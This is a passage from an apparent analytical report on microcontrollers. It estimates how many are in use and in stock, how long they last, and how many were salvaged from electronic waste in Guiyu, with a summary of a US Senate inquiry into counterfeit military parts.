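Cars and factory machines last long enough for shipments before 2012 to matter to the count. IC Insights reports that microcontroller revenue had grown by 2.9 per cent a year since the mid-1990s, while the average price fell by about 6.3 per cent a year from 1997 to 2017. Those rates imply unit growth of about 10 per cent a year. Working backwards from the 7.9 billion ordinary microcontrollers shipped in 2012 gives roughly 6.5 billion for 2010 and 4.4 billion for 2006.

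The estimate below assigns 15 per cent of ordinary chips to vehicles, 15 per cent to industrial and medical equipment, and 70 per cent to consumer products, and divides the consumer share between appliances and shorter-lived electronics. Dividing the sector revenues in the magazine CompoTech Asia by its mid-range prices gives about 11, 19 and 70 per cent of units for the same three groups. The magazine's totals are doubtful, but the proportions are plausible. Cars accounted for a little over 40 per cent of microcontroller revenue in 2021 but a much smaller share of units, because automotive chips are expensive.

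The lifetimes are assumptions, with a wide range for each product. Most bank cards expire after three to five years. S&P Global Mobility, which tracks vehicle registrations, puts the average age of cars on American roads at nearly 13 years, and the typical age at scrapping must be higher.

| Product | Share of ordinary chips | Assumed life in years: short, middle, long | Billions in use at the end of 2025: short, middle, long |
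|---|---|---|---|
| Phones, computers, toys and other electronics | 50% | 3, 5, 7 | 26, 47, 65 |
| Household appliances | 20% | 8, 12, 15 | 29, 39, 44 |
| Industrial, medical and building equipment | 15% | 10, 15, 20 | 26, 33, 37 |
| Vehicles | 15% | 12, 16, 20 | 29, 34, 37 |
| All ordinary microcontrollers | 100% | | about 110, 150, 180 |
| Smartcards, counted separately | | 3, 4, 5 | 26, 36, 47 |

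Two corrections lower the middle estimate. First, products don't all fail at the same age. If the share still in service falls in a straight line from the day of sale and reaches zero at twice the average life, the estimate drops by about a tenth, to 135 billion. Second, the calculation counts all recently shipped chips as being in devices, but several billion are still in warehouses. A fair central estimate is therefore between 125 and 145 billion, or about 17 ordinary microcontrollers per person.

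The result depends more on how long products last than on the disputed shipment totals. Using 22 or 27 billion units for both 2024 and 2025 would change the middle estimate by less than 5 billion. Adding a year to the assumed life of phones and other electronics would raise it by about 9 billion. The shares are also uncertain, especially because the calculation applies the same shares to every year back to 2006.

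As a rough check, 34 billion chips across the 1.5 billion or so cars, trucks and buses in use worldwide is about 23 per vehicle, which is reasonable for a fleet that includes many older models. CompoTech Asia reports far more in new cars, with 90 to 120 microcontrollers in a petrol or diesel car and 150 to 200 in an electric one. But the magazine's figures for automotive chip revenue and prices imply only 17 to 46 in each of the roughly 90 million vehicles built each year. If the higher numbers are right, automotive chips must be much cheaper than the magazine states, and the vehicle share in the table is too low.

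Few of these chips have an internet connection through which a manufacturer or government could change their software. IC Insights estimated that 306 million of the microcontrollers shipped in 2014 went into new internet-connected systems, less than 2 per cent of that year's total. It expected 1.4 billion in 2019, which would have been about 5 per cent. The share has probably grown since, but nobody can reach most installed chips without handling the device.

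### Microcontrollers retired each year

The same lifetimes give the number of chips that leave service. With the middle values, about 13 billion ordinary microcontrollers reached the end of their product's life in 2025:

- Phones, computers and other electronics bought in 2020 contained about 9.2 billion of them.
- Appliances from 2013 contained about 1.7 billion.
- Industrial, medical and building equipment from 2010 contained about 1 billion.
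- Vehicles from 2009 contained about 0.9 billion.

The total rises to about 16 billion with the short lifetimes and falls to 11 billion with the long ones. People also retire roughly 10 billion smartcard chips a year.

From 2006 to 2025, manufacturers shipped about 245 billion ordinary microcontrollers. If about 150 billion remain in devices or warehouses, about 95 billion have left service. Most of these chips still worked when their product was thrown away, since a washing machine usually fails because of its bearings or pump, and people replace phones for many reasons unrelated to the microcontrollers inside. Even so, people could probably recover and use only a small fraction of them.

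The annual flow of chips from discarded products will increase even if chip sales stay flat, because the appliances, machines and vehicles being scrapped now were made when microcontroller sales were much lower. These long-lived products released about 3.6 billion chips in 2025 and will release about 9 billion in 2033, as appliances from 2021, industrial equipment from 2018 and vehicles from 2017 wear out. Those products already exist, so a rule adopted tomorrow would not change the 2033 figure.

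### Unsold and reserve stock

Loose chips are easier to use than chips in devices because they are not soldered to a circuit board or loaded with another company's program, but there are far fewer of them.

Companies usually report inventory in days, the time it would take to sell everything at the current rate. Microchip held 185 days of inventory at the end of March 2026, down from 201 days three months earlier. The 185 days is based on inventory that cost \$1,035 million and goods sold during the quarter that cost \$512 million. Distributors, the wholesalers who supply smaller customers, held another 26 days of Microchip's products.

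At 16 billion a year, the industry ships about 44 million ordinary microcontrollers a day. If every manufacturer held 185 days of stock, as Microchip does, that would come to about 8 billion chips. But Microchip is only one of the five largest suppliers, and its *Form 10-K* (2026) shows that its inventory also includes analog chips, memory and programmable logic. Chipmakers' inventories normally include unfinished silicon wafers too, which can't be used without a packaging plant. A low estimate of 50 days of finished microcontrollers gives about 2 billion.

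By the same conversion, distributors hold about 1.1 billion chips if Microchip's 26 days of stock is typical. Microchip describes that level as near the bottom of its historical range, so 60 days, or 2.6 billion chips, is a reasonable high estimate.

Device makers also hold chips for their production lines. A US Commerce Department survey published in January 2022 found that the median chip buyer's inventory had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than 5 days in 2021, during the shortage. If those medians applied to all ordinary microcontrollers, buyers would have held about 1.9 billion of them in 2019 and fewer than 300 million in 2021. A median is a poor basis for a total, because a few large companies may hold most of the stock, but the drop shows how quickly this part of the supply can shrink.

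Some companies keep more as insurance. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota asked suppliers to hold two to six months of chips for it. At 35 microcontrollers per vehicle and about 10 million vehicles a year, that would be roughly 60 to 175 million chips. The estimate below assumes that device makers as a whole now hold 20 to 60 days of supply, or 0.9 to 2.6 billion chips, including such reserves.

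A *last-time buy* is a final order that customers place when a manufacturer announces it will stop making a chip. They often buy several years' supply, because redesigning and recertifying a medical device or a train controller can cost far more than the chips. Public figures on how many chips customers hold this way are lacking. If 1 per cent of ordinary microcontrollers by volume went out of production each year, and customers bought three to five years' supply and used it steadily, they would be holding between 0.7 billion and 2 billion chips at any time. The true number could be well outside that range. Some manufacturers avoid discontinuing parts, and CompoTech Asia puts the typical life of a Microchip product at 15 to 20 years.

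Specialist companies also buy and store discontinued parts. The largest, Rochester Electronics, advertises a stock of more than 15 billion devices of all kinds. TechInsights' *Total IC Shipments Forecast to Decline 4% in 2023* (2023) gives a total of just over 400 billion integrated circuits for 2022. Based on that total, microcontrollers make up between 7 and 8 per cent of all integrated circuits by number. At that rate Rochester would have about 1.1 billion microcontrollers. Its stock also includes simpler components such as transistors, so the real number may be a few hundred million.

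| Holder | Low estimate (billions) | High estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturers | 2.2 | 8.1 |
| Distributors | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Device makers | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Last-time buys | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Specialists in discontinued parts | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Total | about 5 | about 16 |

The table leaves out government reserves because governments rarely publish figures for them. National stockpiles mostly hold metals, minerals and fuel. Armed forces keep spare chips for particular weapons and vehicles, but these fleets are tiny compared with the consumer market, so the spares probably add little to a total measured in billions.

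The whole loose stock equals four months to a year of ordinary shipments, or roughly one chip for every 10 to 30 in devices. But one million machines with ten microcontrollers each would need only 10 million chips, or 0.2 per cent of the low estimate. A small or medium-sized producer of devices without proof checks could get plenty of microcontrollers from unsold chips alone, as long as the chips' owners were free to sell them.

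### Inventories in late 2026

The stock of uninstalled microcontrollers has probably shrunk from its recent peak. According to TechInsights, automotive chip suppliers' inventories rose from 2022 to a peak at the end of 2024. Microchip's inventory also peaked in December 2024, and by March 2026 the company had cut it by \$321 million, or almost a quarter.

Days of inventory fell in early 2026 mainly because sales picked up. During the first quarter, the value of Microchip's inventory fell by only 2 per cent, while its days of inventory fell by 8 per cent. The company reported that customers' stocks had returned to normal and that many customers were asking for faster delivery. It was also increasing production at its factories, which could rebuild its inventory if demand weakens.

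The amount of loose stock when a proof-checking rule took effect would therefore depend on the market. Buyers would have a few days' supply during a shortage like that of 2021, and warehouses would be full during a glut like that of late 2024. Advance notice of the rule could have a larger effect than either. Customers stockpiled microcontrollers during the pandemic because they feared late deliveries, and they would have a stronger reason to stockpile if they expected ordinary microcontrollers to disappear from sale.

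## How long does a microcontroller keep working?

A microcontroller usually outlasts the product around it. About 0.2 per cent of chips fail at random during 20 years of continuous use, and at moderate temperatures the rest should run for several decades before they wear out. Chips in storage avoid most of that wear, but moisture corrodes a few of them. An estimated 0.1 per cent fail each year in a dry warehouse and 0.5 per cent in a damp building, so 90 to 98 per cent should still work after 20 years.

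A random failure comes from a hidden flaw or an accident and can happen at any age. Wear-out is gradual damage from use that would eventually stop every chip. A chip can also lose its stored program while its circuits still work. The product then stops working, but the chip will run again once someone reloads the program.

### Random failures

Engineers draw a chip's failure rate over its life as a bathtub-shaped curve. The rate starts high while manufacturing defects show up, stays low and flat for years, and climbs when wear-out begins. FIT rates describe the flat part.

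Twenty years of continuous use is about 175,200 hours. At 10 FIT, or 10 failures per billion device-hours, the share of chips that fail in that time is:

10 / 1,000,000,000 × 175,200 = 0.00175, or about 0.18 per cent

If all of the roughly 140 billion ordinary microcontrollers in devices ran continuously at 10 FIT, about 12 million would fail each year. About a thousand times as many leave service each year because the products containing them reach the end of their lives.

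Ten FIT is a cautious figure for a modern chip. *Calculating FIT for a Mission Profile* (Webber, 2015) gives an average of 1.9 FIT for a microcontroller from Webber's employer, Texas Instruments, at ambient temperatures from −5°C to 85°C. The chip spends only 2 per cent of its time at 85°C, but that time accounts for a fifth of the expected failures.

Inverting a failure rate gives the mean time to failure, which at 10 FIT is 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. This figure means only that failures are rare before wear-out begins, and no chip will last that long. Similarly, about one in a thousand people aged 30 die each year, which would give them a mean life of a thousand years if that rate never rose with age.

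### What a six-week test can show

Manufacturers can't wait 20 years for results, so they run chips hot to make them age faster. In Webber's example, a manufacturer runs 231 chips at 125°C for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Engineers convert the result to ordinary temperatures with the Arrhenius equation, which describes how heat speeds up many physical and chemical changes:

Acceleration factor = exp[(Ea / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

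Ea is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), the energy barrier the damaging process has to overcome. Boltzmann's constant, k, is 0.0000862 eV per kelvin, and both temperatures are in kelvins. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, Ea / k is about 8,120. A use temperature of 55°C is 328 kelvins and a test temperature of 125°C is 398, so the second bracket is 0.000536. Multiplying the two gives about 4.35, and e raised to that power is about 78.

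Ageing therefore runs about 78 times as fast at 125°C as at 55°C, so the six-week test is equivalent to nearly nine years at 55°C. A test at 150°C covers more time, because ageing is then 258 times as fast as at 55°C, according to Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations*.

Modern chips normally have to pass this test without a single failure. A perfect result doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero, so manufacturers report an upper limit that is consistent with it. At the usual confidence level of 60 per cent, the limit for a test with no failures is:

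FIT = 0.92 × 1,000,000,000 / (chips × hours × acceleration factor)

If a manufacturer tests 231 chips and sees no failures, the formula gives about 51 FIT at 55°C. With 5,000 chips and no failures, it gives 2.4 FIT. A low rating may therefore show only that the manufacturer tested more chips, and Webber cautions against reading it as a sign of a better product. Even at 51 FIT, fewer than 1 per cent of chips would fail in 20 years.

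The test is weaker evidence about wear-out after several decades. It is equivalent to almost 70 years of use at 30°C only if 0.7 eV is the right activation energy for whatever eventually destroys the chip. *Semiconductor Device Reliability Failure Models* (Blish and Durrant, 2000), a review for the chip industry's research consortium, gives about 0.3 eV for some defects in a transistor's insulation. At 0.3 eV, the acceleration factor drops from 78 to about 6.5, and the six-week test is equivalent to only nine months at 55°C.

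The sample is also small. If a flaw affected one chip in a thousand, a batch of 231 would have about a four in five chance of containing no flawed chips. Testing at steady heat also gives little information about the effects of moisture, or about the strain of warming up and cooling down thousands of times. Webber's FIT figures cover only the silicon, not the package or the loss of stored data.

### How the silicon wears out

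*Electromigration* damages the wires inside a chip. Electrons moving through a very thin wire collide with its metal atoms and push some of them along. Where more atoms leave than arrive, small gaps form and grow until they block the current. The displaced atoms build up elsewhere, and can crack the insulation and cause a short circuit. Black's equation gives the time this takes:

Time to failure = A × (J − J_crit)^(−N) × exp(Ea / kT)

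A depends on the material and the manufacturing process. J is the current density, the current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area, and J_crit is the threshold below which the wire does not fail. N is usually between 1 and 2. When N is 2 and the current is far above the threshold, halving the current makes the wire last four times as long. The threshold is higher for short wires, so many of them never fail this way.

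Heat shortens the wire's life through the last term. Blish and Durrant compare a chip at 50°C in an office computer with one at 80°C in a laptop, where the current density is also 25 per cent higher. The wires in the office computer last at least 15 times as long, mostly because they are cooler.

According to Webber's *Calculating Useful Lifetimes of Embedded Processors* (2014), electromigration limits the useful life of most chip technologies. Texas Instruments designs its industrial processors to run continuously for 10 years with the silicon at 105°C. The same design should last two years at 125°C, and Webber expects 20 years at 90°C. His acceleration factors imply about 125 years at 65°C, although nobody has run a chip long enough to check this.

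Real equipment rarely stays that hot. Webber describes a solar inverter that had to run continuously for 15 years, converting a solar panel's output for the grid. Its processor spent most of that time at 75 to 80°C, and the total wear equalled 3.4 years at 105°C, about a third of what the design allows.

*Gate-oxide breakdown* affects transistors. A transistor's control electrode, the gate, sits on a very thin layer of insulating oxide. The voltage across the oxide weakens its chemical bonds, and heat breaks some of them. Defects accumulate until they form a conducting path through the layer, which short-circuits the transistor. One widely used formula is:

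Time to failure = A × exp(−γ × E) × exp(Ea / kT)

E is the electric field, equal to the voltage divided by the thickness of the oxide, and γ measures how sensitive the oxide is to it. Blish and Durrant give a typical γ of about 3 when E is in millions of volts per centimetre, so each additional million volts per centimetre cuts the lifetime by a factor of about 20. An oxide 10 nanometres thick has a field of 5 million volts per centimetre at 5 volts. Raising the supply to 5.5 volts would shorten its life by a factor of about 4.5. In another formula, the damage depends on the current through the oxide, but long tests at low fields fit the field formula better.

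*Bias temperature instability* is a slower change in the same part of the transistor. Holding a voltage on the gate at high temperature breaks bonds where the oxide meets the silicon and traps charge there. The transistor then needs a higher voltage to switch on, so it works more slowly. More heat and a stronger field speed up the change, but some of it reverses when the voltage is removed. The shift also slows with time, and in common models, ten times as long under voltage produces only about one and a half times the shift. Texas Instruments (2022) checked for this effect, along with electromigration and oxide damage, when it assessed extended operating life for a recent processor family.

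*Hot-carrier damage* happens while current flows through a transistor. A strong field near one end of the channel accelerates some electrons so much that they enter the oxide and damage it. The damage grows with the voltage and, unusually, is worse in the cold, because vibrating atoms in warm silicon slow the electrons down. Blish and Durrant give it a negative activation energy of −0.1 to −0.2 eV, so in their example it builds up about eight times as fast at −40°C as at 50°C. The damage usually slows a circuit and seldom stops it. An owner can often compensate for it, and for bias temperature instability, by running the chip at a lower clock speed.

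### Damage to the package

The package around the silicon can fail first. In many chips, gold wires connect the outer pins to aluminium pads on the silicon. Over years of heat the two metals combine, gaps open in the joint, and eventually the wire lifts off. Texas Instruments' *Plastic Encapsulant Impact on Au/Al Ball Bond Intermetallic Life* reports that, before manufacturers added halogen-based flame retardants to the plastic packaging, this rarely mattered within 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

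Repeated heating and cooling also causes failures, because the materials in a package expand by different amounts. Each cycle strains the wires and solder, which can eventually break. A cracked solder joint on the circuit board can make a product fail even if the microcontroller is undamaged.

### Why older designs usually last longer

Shrinking transistors makes most kinds of wear-out harder to control. Narrower wires tend to carry denser current, which speeds up electromigration. A thinner oxide or a shorter channel produces a stronger electric field at the same voltage. Designers have lowered supply voltages to compensate, but by less than they have shrunk the transistors.

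Most existing microcontrollers come from manufacturing processes of 40 nanometres or larger, which are much less advanced than those used for phone processors. Webber's simple lifetime calculation needs extra checks for processes of 28 nanometres and smaller. The formula above applies to gate oxides thicker than about 4 nanometres. Old chips that run at 5 volts generally have oxides this thick, but the core transistors of many newer chips have thinner ones.

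However, chips made with older processes don't always last longer. Some early chips used aluminium wires without copper, which are more prone to electromigration, and old plastic packages may corrode more easily. Webber also expects old and new chips to fail at similar rates in practice, since designers aim to delay wear-out until long after most products are obsolete. An older process mainly provides a larger safety margin for use beyond that point.

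### How long the program lasts

A microcontroller's flash memory stores each bit as electric charge on a tiny piece of insulated material. The charge leaks away over the years, faster in heat, until the chip misreads some bits. Rewriting also weakens the insulation by forcing electrons through it. Manufacturers therefore guarantee a retention time and a number of rewrites.

The table compares the limits in a Microchip datasheet with those in Microchip's *NVM Block (Flash, Data Flash, NVM Configuration Rows) Electrical Specifications* and STMicroelectronics' *STM32F103ZE Datasheet*, which covers a popular 32-bit chip.

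| Datasheet | Earlier rewrites | Temperature | Guaranteed retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microchip, first datasheet | Up to 100 | 55°C | 25 years |
| Microchip, first datasheet | Up to 25,000 | 55°C | 10 years |
| Microchip, NVM Block | 1,000 | 85°C | 20 years |
| Microchip, NVM Block | 10,000 | 85°C | 10 years |
| Microchip, NVM Block | 1,000 | 105°C | 5.5 years |
| STMicroelectronics, STM32F103ZE | 1,000 | 85°C | 30 years |
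| STMicroelectronics, STM32F103ZE | 10,000 | 55°C | 20 years |

These are minimums, and typical performance is much better. The first datasheet lists typical retention of more than 100 years after up to 100 rewrites, and 50 years after 25,000. It lists typical endurance as 150,000 rewrites, six times the guaranteed minimum.

The guaranteed number of rewrites varies more between chips. Microchip's *Features*, a datasheet correction, lists 1,000 for one chip, with 40 years of data retention at 55°C. STMicroelectronics' *STM32U5 Flash memory* lists 10,000 for most of the memory and 100,000 for a reserved part.

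Mike (2021), a user on STMicroelectronics' forum, reported erasing and rewriting part of a chip's flash nearly 600,000 times without an error, although it was guaranteed for only 10,000. But he read the data back immediately after each rewrite, and worn memory can pass that check and still lose its contents within months.

Reprogramming a chip restores the charge in its memory, which restarts the retention period. It can't repair damaged insulation, and it adds a little more damage. Most products use very few of their guaranteed rewrites. A device updated monthly for 15 years would use 180, well under the lowest guarantee above. The main exception is devices that constantly record data in flash.

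Retention therefore limits the life of an untouched product much more than it limits the supply of chips, because anyone reusing a microcontroller would replace the old program. But a few chips keep factory calibration values or start-up code in similar memory, and ordinary reprogramming may not restore those.

### Chips on the shelf

Most of the wear-out mechanisms described above need power, so switching a chip off "stops the clock" for them, in Webber's words. But moisture can corrode the metal inside a stored chip, and oxidation on its pins can prevent solder from sticking. Moisture in the plastic can also turn to steam during soldering and crack the package.

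In one common formula for corrosion, a chip's time to failure is proportional to relative humidity raised to the power −2.7, so halving the humidity makes the chip last about 6.5 times as long. Blish and Durrant caution that researchers had little data below 85 per cent humidity, the range in which almost all warehouses operate.

In a Texas Instruments study, *Component Reliability After Long Term Storage*, Madsen (2008) examined twenty products that had spent 2 to 17 years in the company's warehouses at up to 40°C and 90 per cent humidity. He found no corrosion or deterioration on the pins of the ten he inspected under a microscope, and solder stuck to old pins as well as it did to new ones. The packing was less durable, with standard moisture-proof bags keeping chips dry for only 32 months and special long-term bags for more than five years.

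Smith, Lange and colleagues repeated the work in 2021 with 56 batches of chips that were 10 to 21 years old (*Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices*). The chips had been stored in warehouses that stayed below 30°C and 80 per cent humidity. The team took 5 to 10 chips from each batch, baked them for four hours to simulate further ageing, soldered them at about 240°C and inspected the joints. None of the 483 chips failed. They included 18 microcontrollers from three batches, one of which was 18 years old.

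None of the 483 chips failed the soldering test, which suggests that fewer than about 0.6 per cent would fail to solder if the batches were typical. The paper reports no electrical measurements for individual batches, so it gives less direct evidence that the circuits still work. Texas Instruments also had a commercial interest in the findings, since buyers often reject old stock, and it used them to justify removing its limits on storage time.

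Rochester Electronics' *The Effects of Long Term Storage on Solderability of Semiconductor Components* reaches a similar conclusion, citing tests by the chipmaker Allegro in which parts soldered well after up to 10 years of storage in ordinary conditions. Rochester's business depends on old chips, so it too benefits from this finding. *Solderability after Long Term Storage*, from the consultancy DfR Solutions, is more cautious and calls soldering the main challenge in long-term storage.

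### A yearly loss rate

The best evidence on electrical failure comes from a US Army programme that stored 1,200 simple logic chips, without power, in missile containers at bases in Florida, Alaska and Arizona and on a supply ship. *Failure Analysis for the Dual Input Quad NAND Gate CD4011* (Sorensen, 2004) reports that eight chips had failed after 4.5 years in the containers, or 7.3 years including testing and transport. Seven of the eight were among the 300 chips on the ship.

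Sorensen, a corrosion specialist at Sandia National Laboratories, dissolved the plastic and found corrosion on the aluminium pads where the wires attach. Those pads lack the protective coating that covers the rest of the chip. Corrosion needs both moisture and a contaminant such as chloride. Moisture passes through the plastic easily, but Sorensen concluded that the contaminant had probably been inside since manufacture. This would explain why most chips survived the same conditions.

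| Storage | Chips | Failures | Loss per year over 7.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 300 | 7 | 0.32% |
| Bases on land | 900 | 1 | 0.015% |
| All | 1,200 | 8 | 0.09% |

If only the 4.5 years in the containers count, the loss on the ship rises to about 0.5 per cent a year.

These figures support a yearly loss of about 0.1 per cent for microcontrollers in a dry warehouse and 0.5 per cent in a damp building. The estimate for dry storage is well above the result on land because that result depends on a single failure and the logic chip had only 14 pins. A microcontroller with 64 pins has more than four times as many pads that could corrode. If the risk rises in proportion, the yearly loss for chips of that size on the ship might be 1.5 per cent, or about a quarter of the stock over 20 years.

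The failure rate may also change with age. All eight failures appeared after the previous test, about three years earlier, and Sorensen expected more. But these chips dated from 1994 or earlier, and manufacturers have since improved their plastics. Chips taken from discarded equipment could fail at a higher rate than either estimate, because they have already been used for years and heated at least one extra time.

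### Equipment in long service

Field records are the best check on laboratory tests, though few projects have tracked the same electronics for two decades. IceCube, a neutrino detector, provides an unusually good record. Its 5,484 light-sensing modules are frozen into the Antarctic ice, where nobody can repair them. The team installed the first in 2005, and *Transforming Antarctic Ice into a Cherenkov Neutrino Detector* (2024) reports that 98.3 per cent of all modules still worked after 13 years of full operation. About 1 per cent had failed while the team was lowering them or as the water around them froze.

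The early data were less certain. *The IceCube Data Acquisition System* (2008) reported at most three failures of the main circuit boards in 3,260 module-years, which suggested that about 97 per cent of modules might survive 25 years. *The IceCube Neutrino Observatory* (2016) predicted 97.4 per cent survival in 2030, assuming a constant failure rate and no ageing. By then, modules had failed at an average rate of 4.1 a year since installation, but only 1.7 a year since the detector was completed. By 2024 the rate had fallen below one a year.

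A falling failure rate fits the bathtub curve before wear-out begins, and the oldest modules had by then been in the ice for almost 19 years. One failure a year among about 5,400 modules is roughly 21 FIT for a whole module, including its light sensor and power supply. The cold ice slows most kinds of wear, and its steady temperature prevents repeated expansion and contraction. The team also tested every module thoroughly before installing it, so cheap consumer electronics would probably do worse.

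The Pierre Auger Observatory, which detects cosmic rays with more than 1,660 outdoor stations in Argentina, is a harsher test. *The Pierre Auger Observatory Upgrade* (2016) puts the failure rate of the stations' electronic boards at about 1 per cent a year, or about 1,140 FIT per board. That is more than fifty times the IceCube figure, and at that rate 18 per cent of the boards would fail in 20 years. Any of a board's many components and connections can cause a failure, so the rate for a single chip must be much lower.

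Commercial equipment has to last about as long. Webber reports that Texas Instruments' customers have asked for 15 years of continuous operation in telephone equipment, factory controllers and water meters, and 20 years in electricity meters. These are design targets and do not show how many meters lasted that long.

Evidence on microcontrollers older than 20 years is mostly informal. Many cars from the early 2000s still run with their original engine computers, and enthusiasts still type on 1980s IBM keyboards that contain microcontrollers. These examples show that some chips can work for 40 years, but nobody has counted the failures.

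## How large has the harvesting of chips from electronic waste been?

Traders in southern China openly recovered working chips from electronic waste for at least 20 years, but nobody seems to have counted the chips. The town of Guiyu was the largest centre. At its peak, around 2008, its traders probably sold no more than about 125 million used microcontrollers a year, and 8 to 25 million is more plausible. Manufacturers now ship 125 million ordinary microcontrollers in less than three days.

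These estimates come from the town's reported revenue and some assumed prices, so they could be wrong by a large factor. A better-known US Senate inquiry found more than a million suspect parts in military supply chains, but it counted only detected fraud, so it gives only a very low minimum for the number of harvested chips.

### A town that lived on scrap

Guiyu is in Shantou, a coastal city in Guangdong province. Frequent floods made farming in Guiyu unreliable, so many residents collected scrap such as feathers, tins and boxes. In *Explaining Industrial Cluster Evolution*, Guo (2025) uses 85 interviews with workers and officials in Guiyu and Shenzhen, the manufacturing city next to Hong Kong, to trace the move into electronics. In the 1980s, scrap collectors from the village of Beilin came across foreign electronic waste in Shenzhen and found it paid much better than plastic or cardboard.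 They took it home to dismantle, and relatives and neighbours soon joined them.

Much of the waste came from richer countries through Hong Kong and Taiwan. China banned most imports of electronic waste in 2000, but shipments continued. *Transforming and integrating informal sectors into formal e-waste management system* (Wang, Zhao and Handwerker, 2022) reports that 70 per cent of the electronic waste China received in 2009 was illegal. At the peak, Guiyu had about 160,000 residents and 60,000 migrant workers, and 21 of its 27 villages took part in the trade.

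Families did most of the work at home. Dealers bought waste by the truckload, sometimes after only a look through the container doors, and sold it to workshops that each handled one kind of equipment. Those workshops passed the circuit boards to specialists, who separated the components and sold the rest for its metal. Appliances that needed only simple repairs went to second-hand markets in Shenzhen and nearby Chendian.

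Clans, groups of families sharing a surname and usually a village, controlled access to waste and buyers. Beilin and Huamei specialised in circuit boards, while villages to the south handled plastic. According to Guo, few workers knew what the chips did. They saved the parts that buyers kept asking for. Buyers probably seldom asked for cheap microcontrollers that still held another company's program.

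Wang and colleagues report that reuse and refurbishment brought in as much as 80 per cent of the industry's revenue. That share covers much more than chips, including used motors bought by toy factories in neighbouring towns. Gold recovery competed with reuse because it destroys the chip. At its height, Guiyu extracted up to 15 tonnes of gold a year, about 5 per cent of China's production.

Thomas Sharpe, vice-president of the American parts distributor SMT, visited Shantou in July 2008. His account appears in *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2012), the Senate Armed Services Committee's record of a November 2011 hearing. He saw scrap piled outside buildings across large areas of the town, bins of expensive brand-name components taken from old boards, and workshops relabelling used parts for sale. People there told him they saw the business as recycling, not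 theft.

Some of the harvested chips were old. *Counterfeit Semiconductors* (Toohey, 2011) quotes a Guiyu trader who told *BusinessWeek* in 2008 that all the dates on his chips were fake. He said the chips came from boards of the 1980s and 1990s, but customers wanted parts made after 2000. His chips were therefore between about 9 and 28 years old when he sold them. This fits the evidence that most chips outlast the equipment around them, although it doesn't show how many of his chips worked.

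### Reported tonnage

| Period | Reported amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 to 2005 | More than 20 million tonnes, or about 1.5 million a year | Electronic waste processed in Guiyu |
| 2008 | 1.27 million tonnes | Electronic waste received |
| 2009 | 1.94 million tonnes | Electronic waste processed |
| 2012 | 1.55 million tonnes a year | Electronic waste and waste plastics |
| After the clean-up | 1.08 million tonnes a year | Claimed capacity of the industrial park |

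The figures up to 2009 come from the district government, and the jump of more than 50 per cent between 2008 and 2009 suggests that they are rough. It is also hard to estimate the quantity of chips from them, because they combine circuit boards with computer casings, which contain no chips. Together, the two made up 73 per cent of the weight in 2008.

Guiyu handled only a small part of the world's electronic waste. The United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor 2024* estimates that people discarded 62 million tonnes in 2022, of which 22.3 per cent was recorded as formally collected and recycled. A good deal of the other 48 million tonnes went to landfill with household rubbish rather than to towns like Guiyu, so informal recyclers probably process less of the world's electronic waste than the roughly 80 per cent commonly claimed.

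### Import bans and the industrial park

The early import bans changed the mix of waste more than the amount. After China banned imports of discarded household appliances in July 2002, Guiyu's intake of them fell by more than 80 per cent, to between 20,000 and 30,000 tonnes a year, but its total intake of waste stayed above a million tonnes. When officials closed workshops, the owners moved to outlying villages or worked at night.

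A later campaign had more effect because it gave the workshops a new industrial park to move into. When planning for the park began in 2012, about 5,000 unlicensed workshops and 60,000 people were in the trade. The local government shut about 2,000 workshops in 2013 and more than 700 in 2014. Of those that survived, 1,243 circuit-board workshops merged into 29 companies inside the park, and 218 plastics workshops merged into 20. The park opened in stages between 2014 and 2017 and accepts only domestic waste. In 2020, China announced a complete ban on solid-waste imports, starting in 2021.

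Chip recovery continued in the park. Wang and colleagues, who visited and interviewed managers, describe workers who take boards apart by hand, test the components and sell the working ones second-hand. CGTN's *China's e-waste town becomes national recycling hub* (2025), a Chinese state television report, calls the park "fully automated", which is hard to reconcile with that account, but also mentions the recovery of reusable parts. In late 2015, the Basel Action Network, a campaign group that tracks hazardous waste, found workers still processing large numbers of boards by hand, according to Resource Recycling (2015). The main improvement was the addition of hoods to draw off the fumes.

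The business shrank. The park has about 3,500 employees, and its output was worth 1.47 billion yuan in 2018, a third less than the 2.2 billion that Guiyu's recyclers produced in 2008. A worker told the South China Morning Post that the move had made the town cleaner but reduced incomes. Mujezinovic likewise found in *Electronic Waste in Guiyu* (2019) that workers were less exposed to poisons but poorer. Part of the area turned to textiles. In April 2022, Guo photographed empty offices that had belonged to trading companies.

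The park's claimed capacity of 1.08 million tonnes may overstate its activity. Wang and colleagues list capacities for four recycling plants, which total only 135,000 tonnes, so manual dismantling and plastics would have to account for nearly all the rest. Some of the foreign waste that once came to Guiyu now goes to countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, and chip recovery may have moved there too.

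### The Senate inquiry

In March 2011, the US Senate Armed Services Committee announced an investigation into counterfeit parts in military equipment. Its definition of "counterfeit" covered outright fakes and used parts made to look new, so a genuine chip salvaged from scrap counted if the seller hid its history.

Committee staff asked several large defence contractors, and some of the companies that test parts for them, to list the suspected counterfeits they had found over two years. The companies reported about 1,800 cases involving more than one million parts. Staff then traced about 100 of the cases back from seller to seller, using purchase orders, invoices and test reports. They could not investigate in China because the Chinese government refused them entry.

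The Senate Armed Services Committee traced more than 70 per cent of the suspect parts in the selected cases to China (*Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain*, 2012). Britain and Canada came next, and the committee found companies in both countries reselling parts from China. It also found that the 1,800 cases involved more than 650 suppliers, each with suppliers of its own.

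Senator Carl Levin, the chairman, told the hearing that much of the material for counterfeits was electronic waste shipped to China from the United States and elsewhere. He relied on Sharpe's visit and a Commerce Department study, among other evidence. The committee's eight conclusions include no figure for the share of material that came from electronic waste.

One case shows how a salvaged chip could reach an aircraft. In December 2009, an ice-detection module for a US Navy patrol plane failed because a chip had fallen out of its socket. BAE Systems, which made the module, found that this chip and dozens of others from the same batch were used parts sold as new. It had bought about 300 of the chips through a California testing company, which had inspected only the first 50. The testing company had bought them from a Florida dealer, who got them from a company in Shenzhen.

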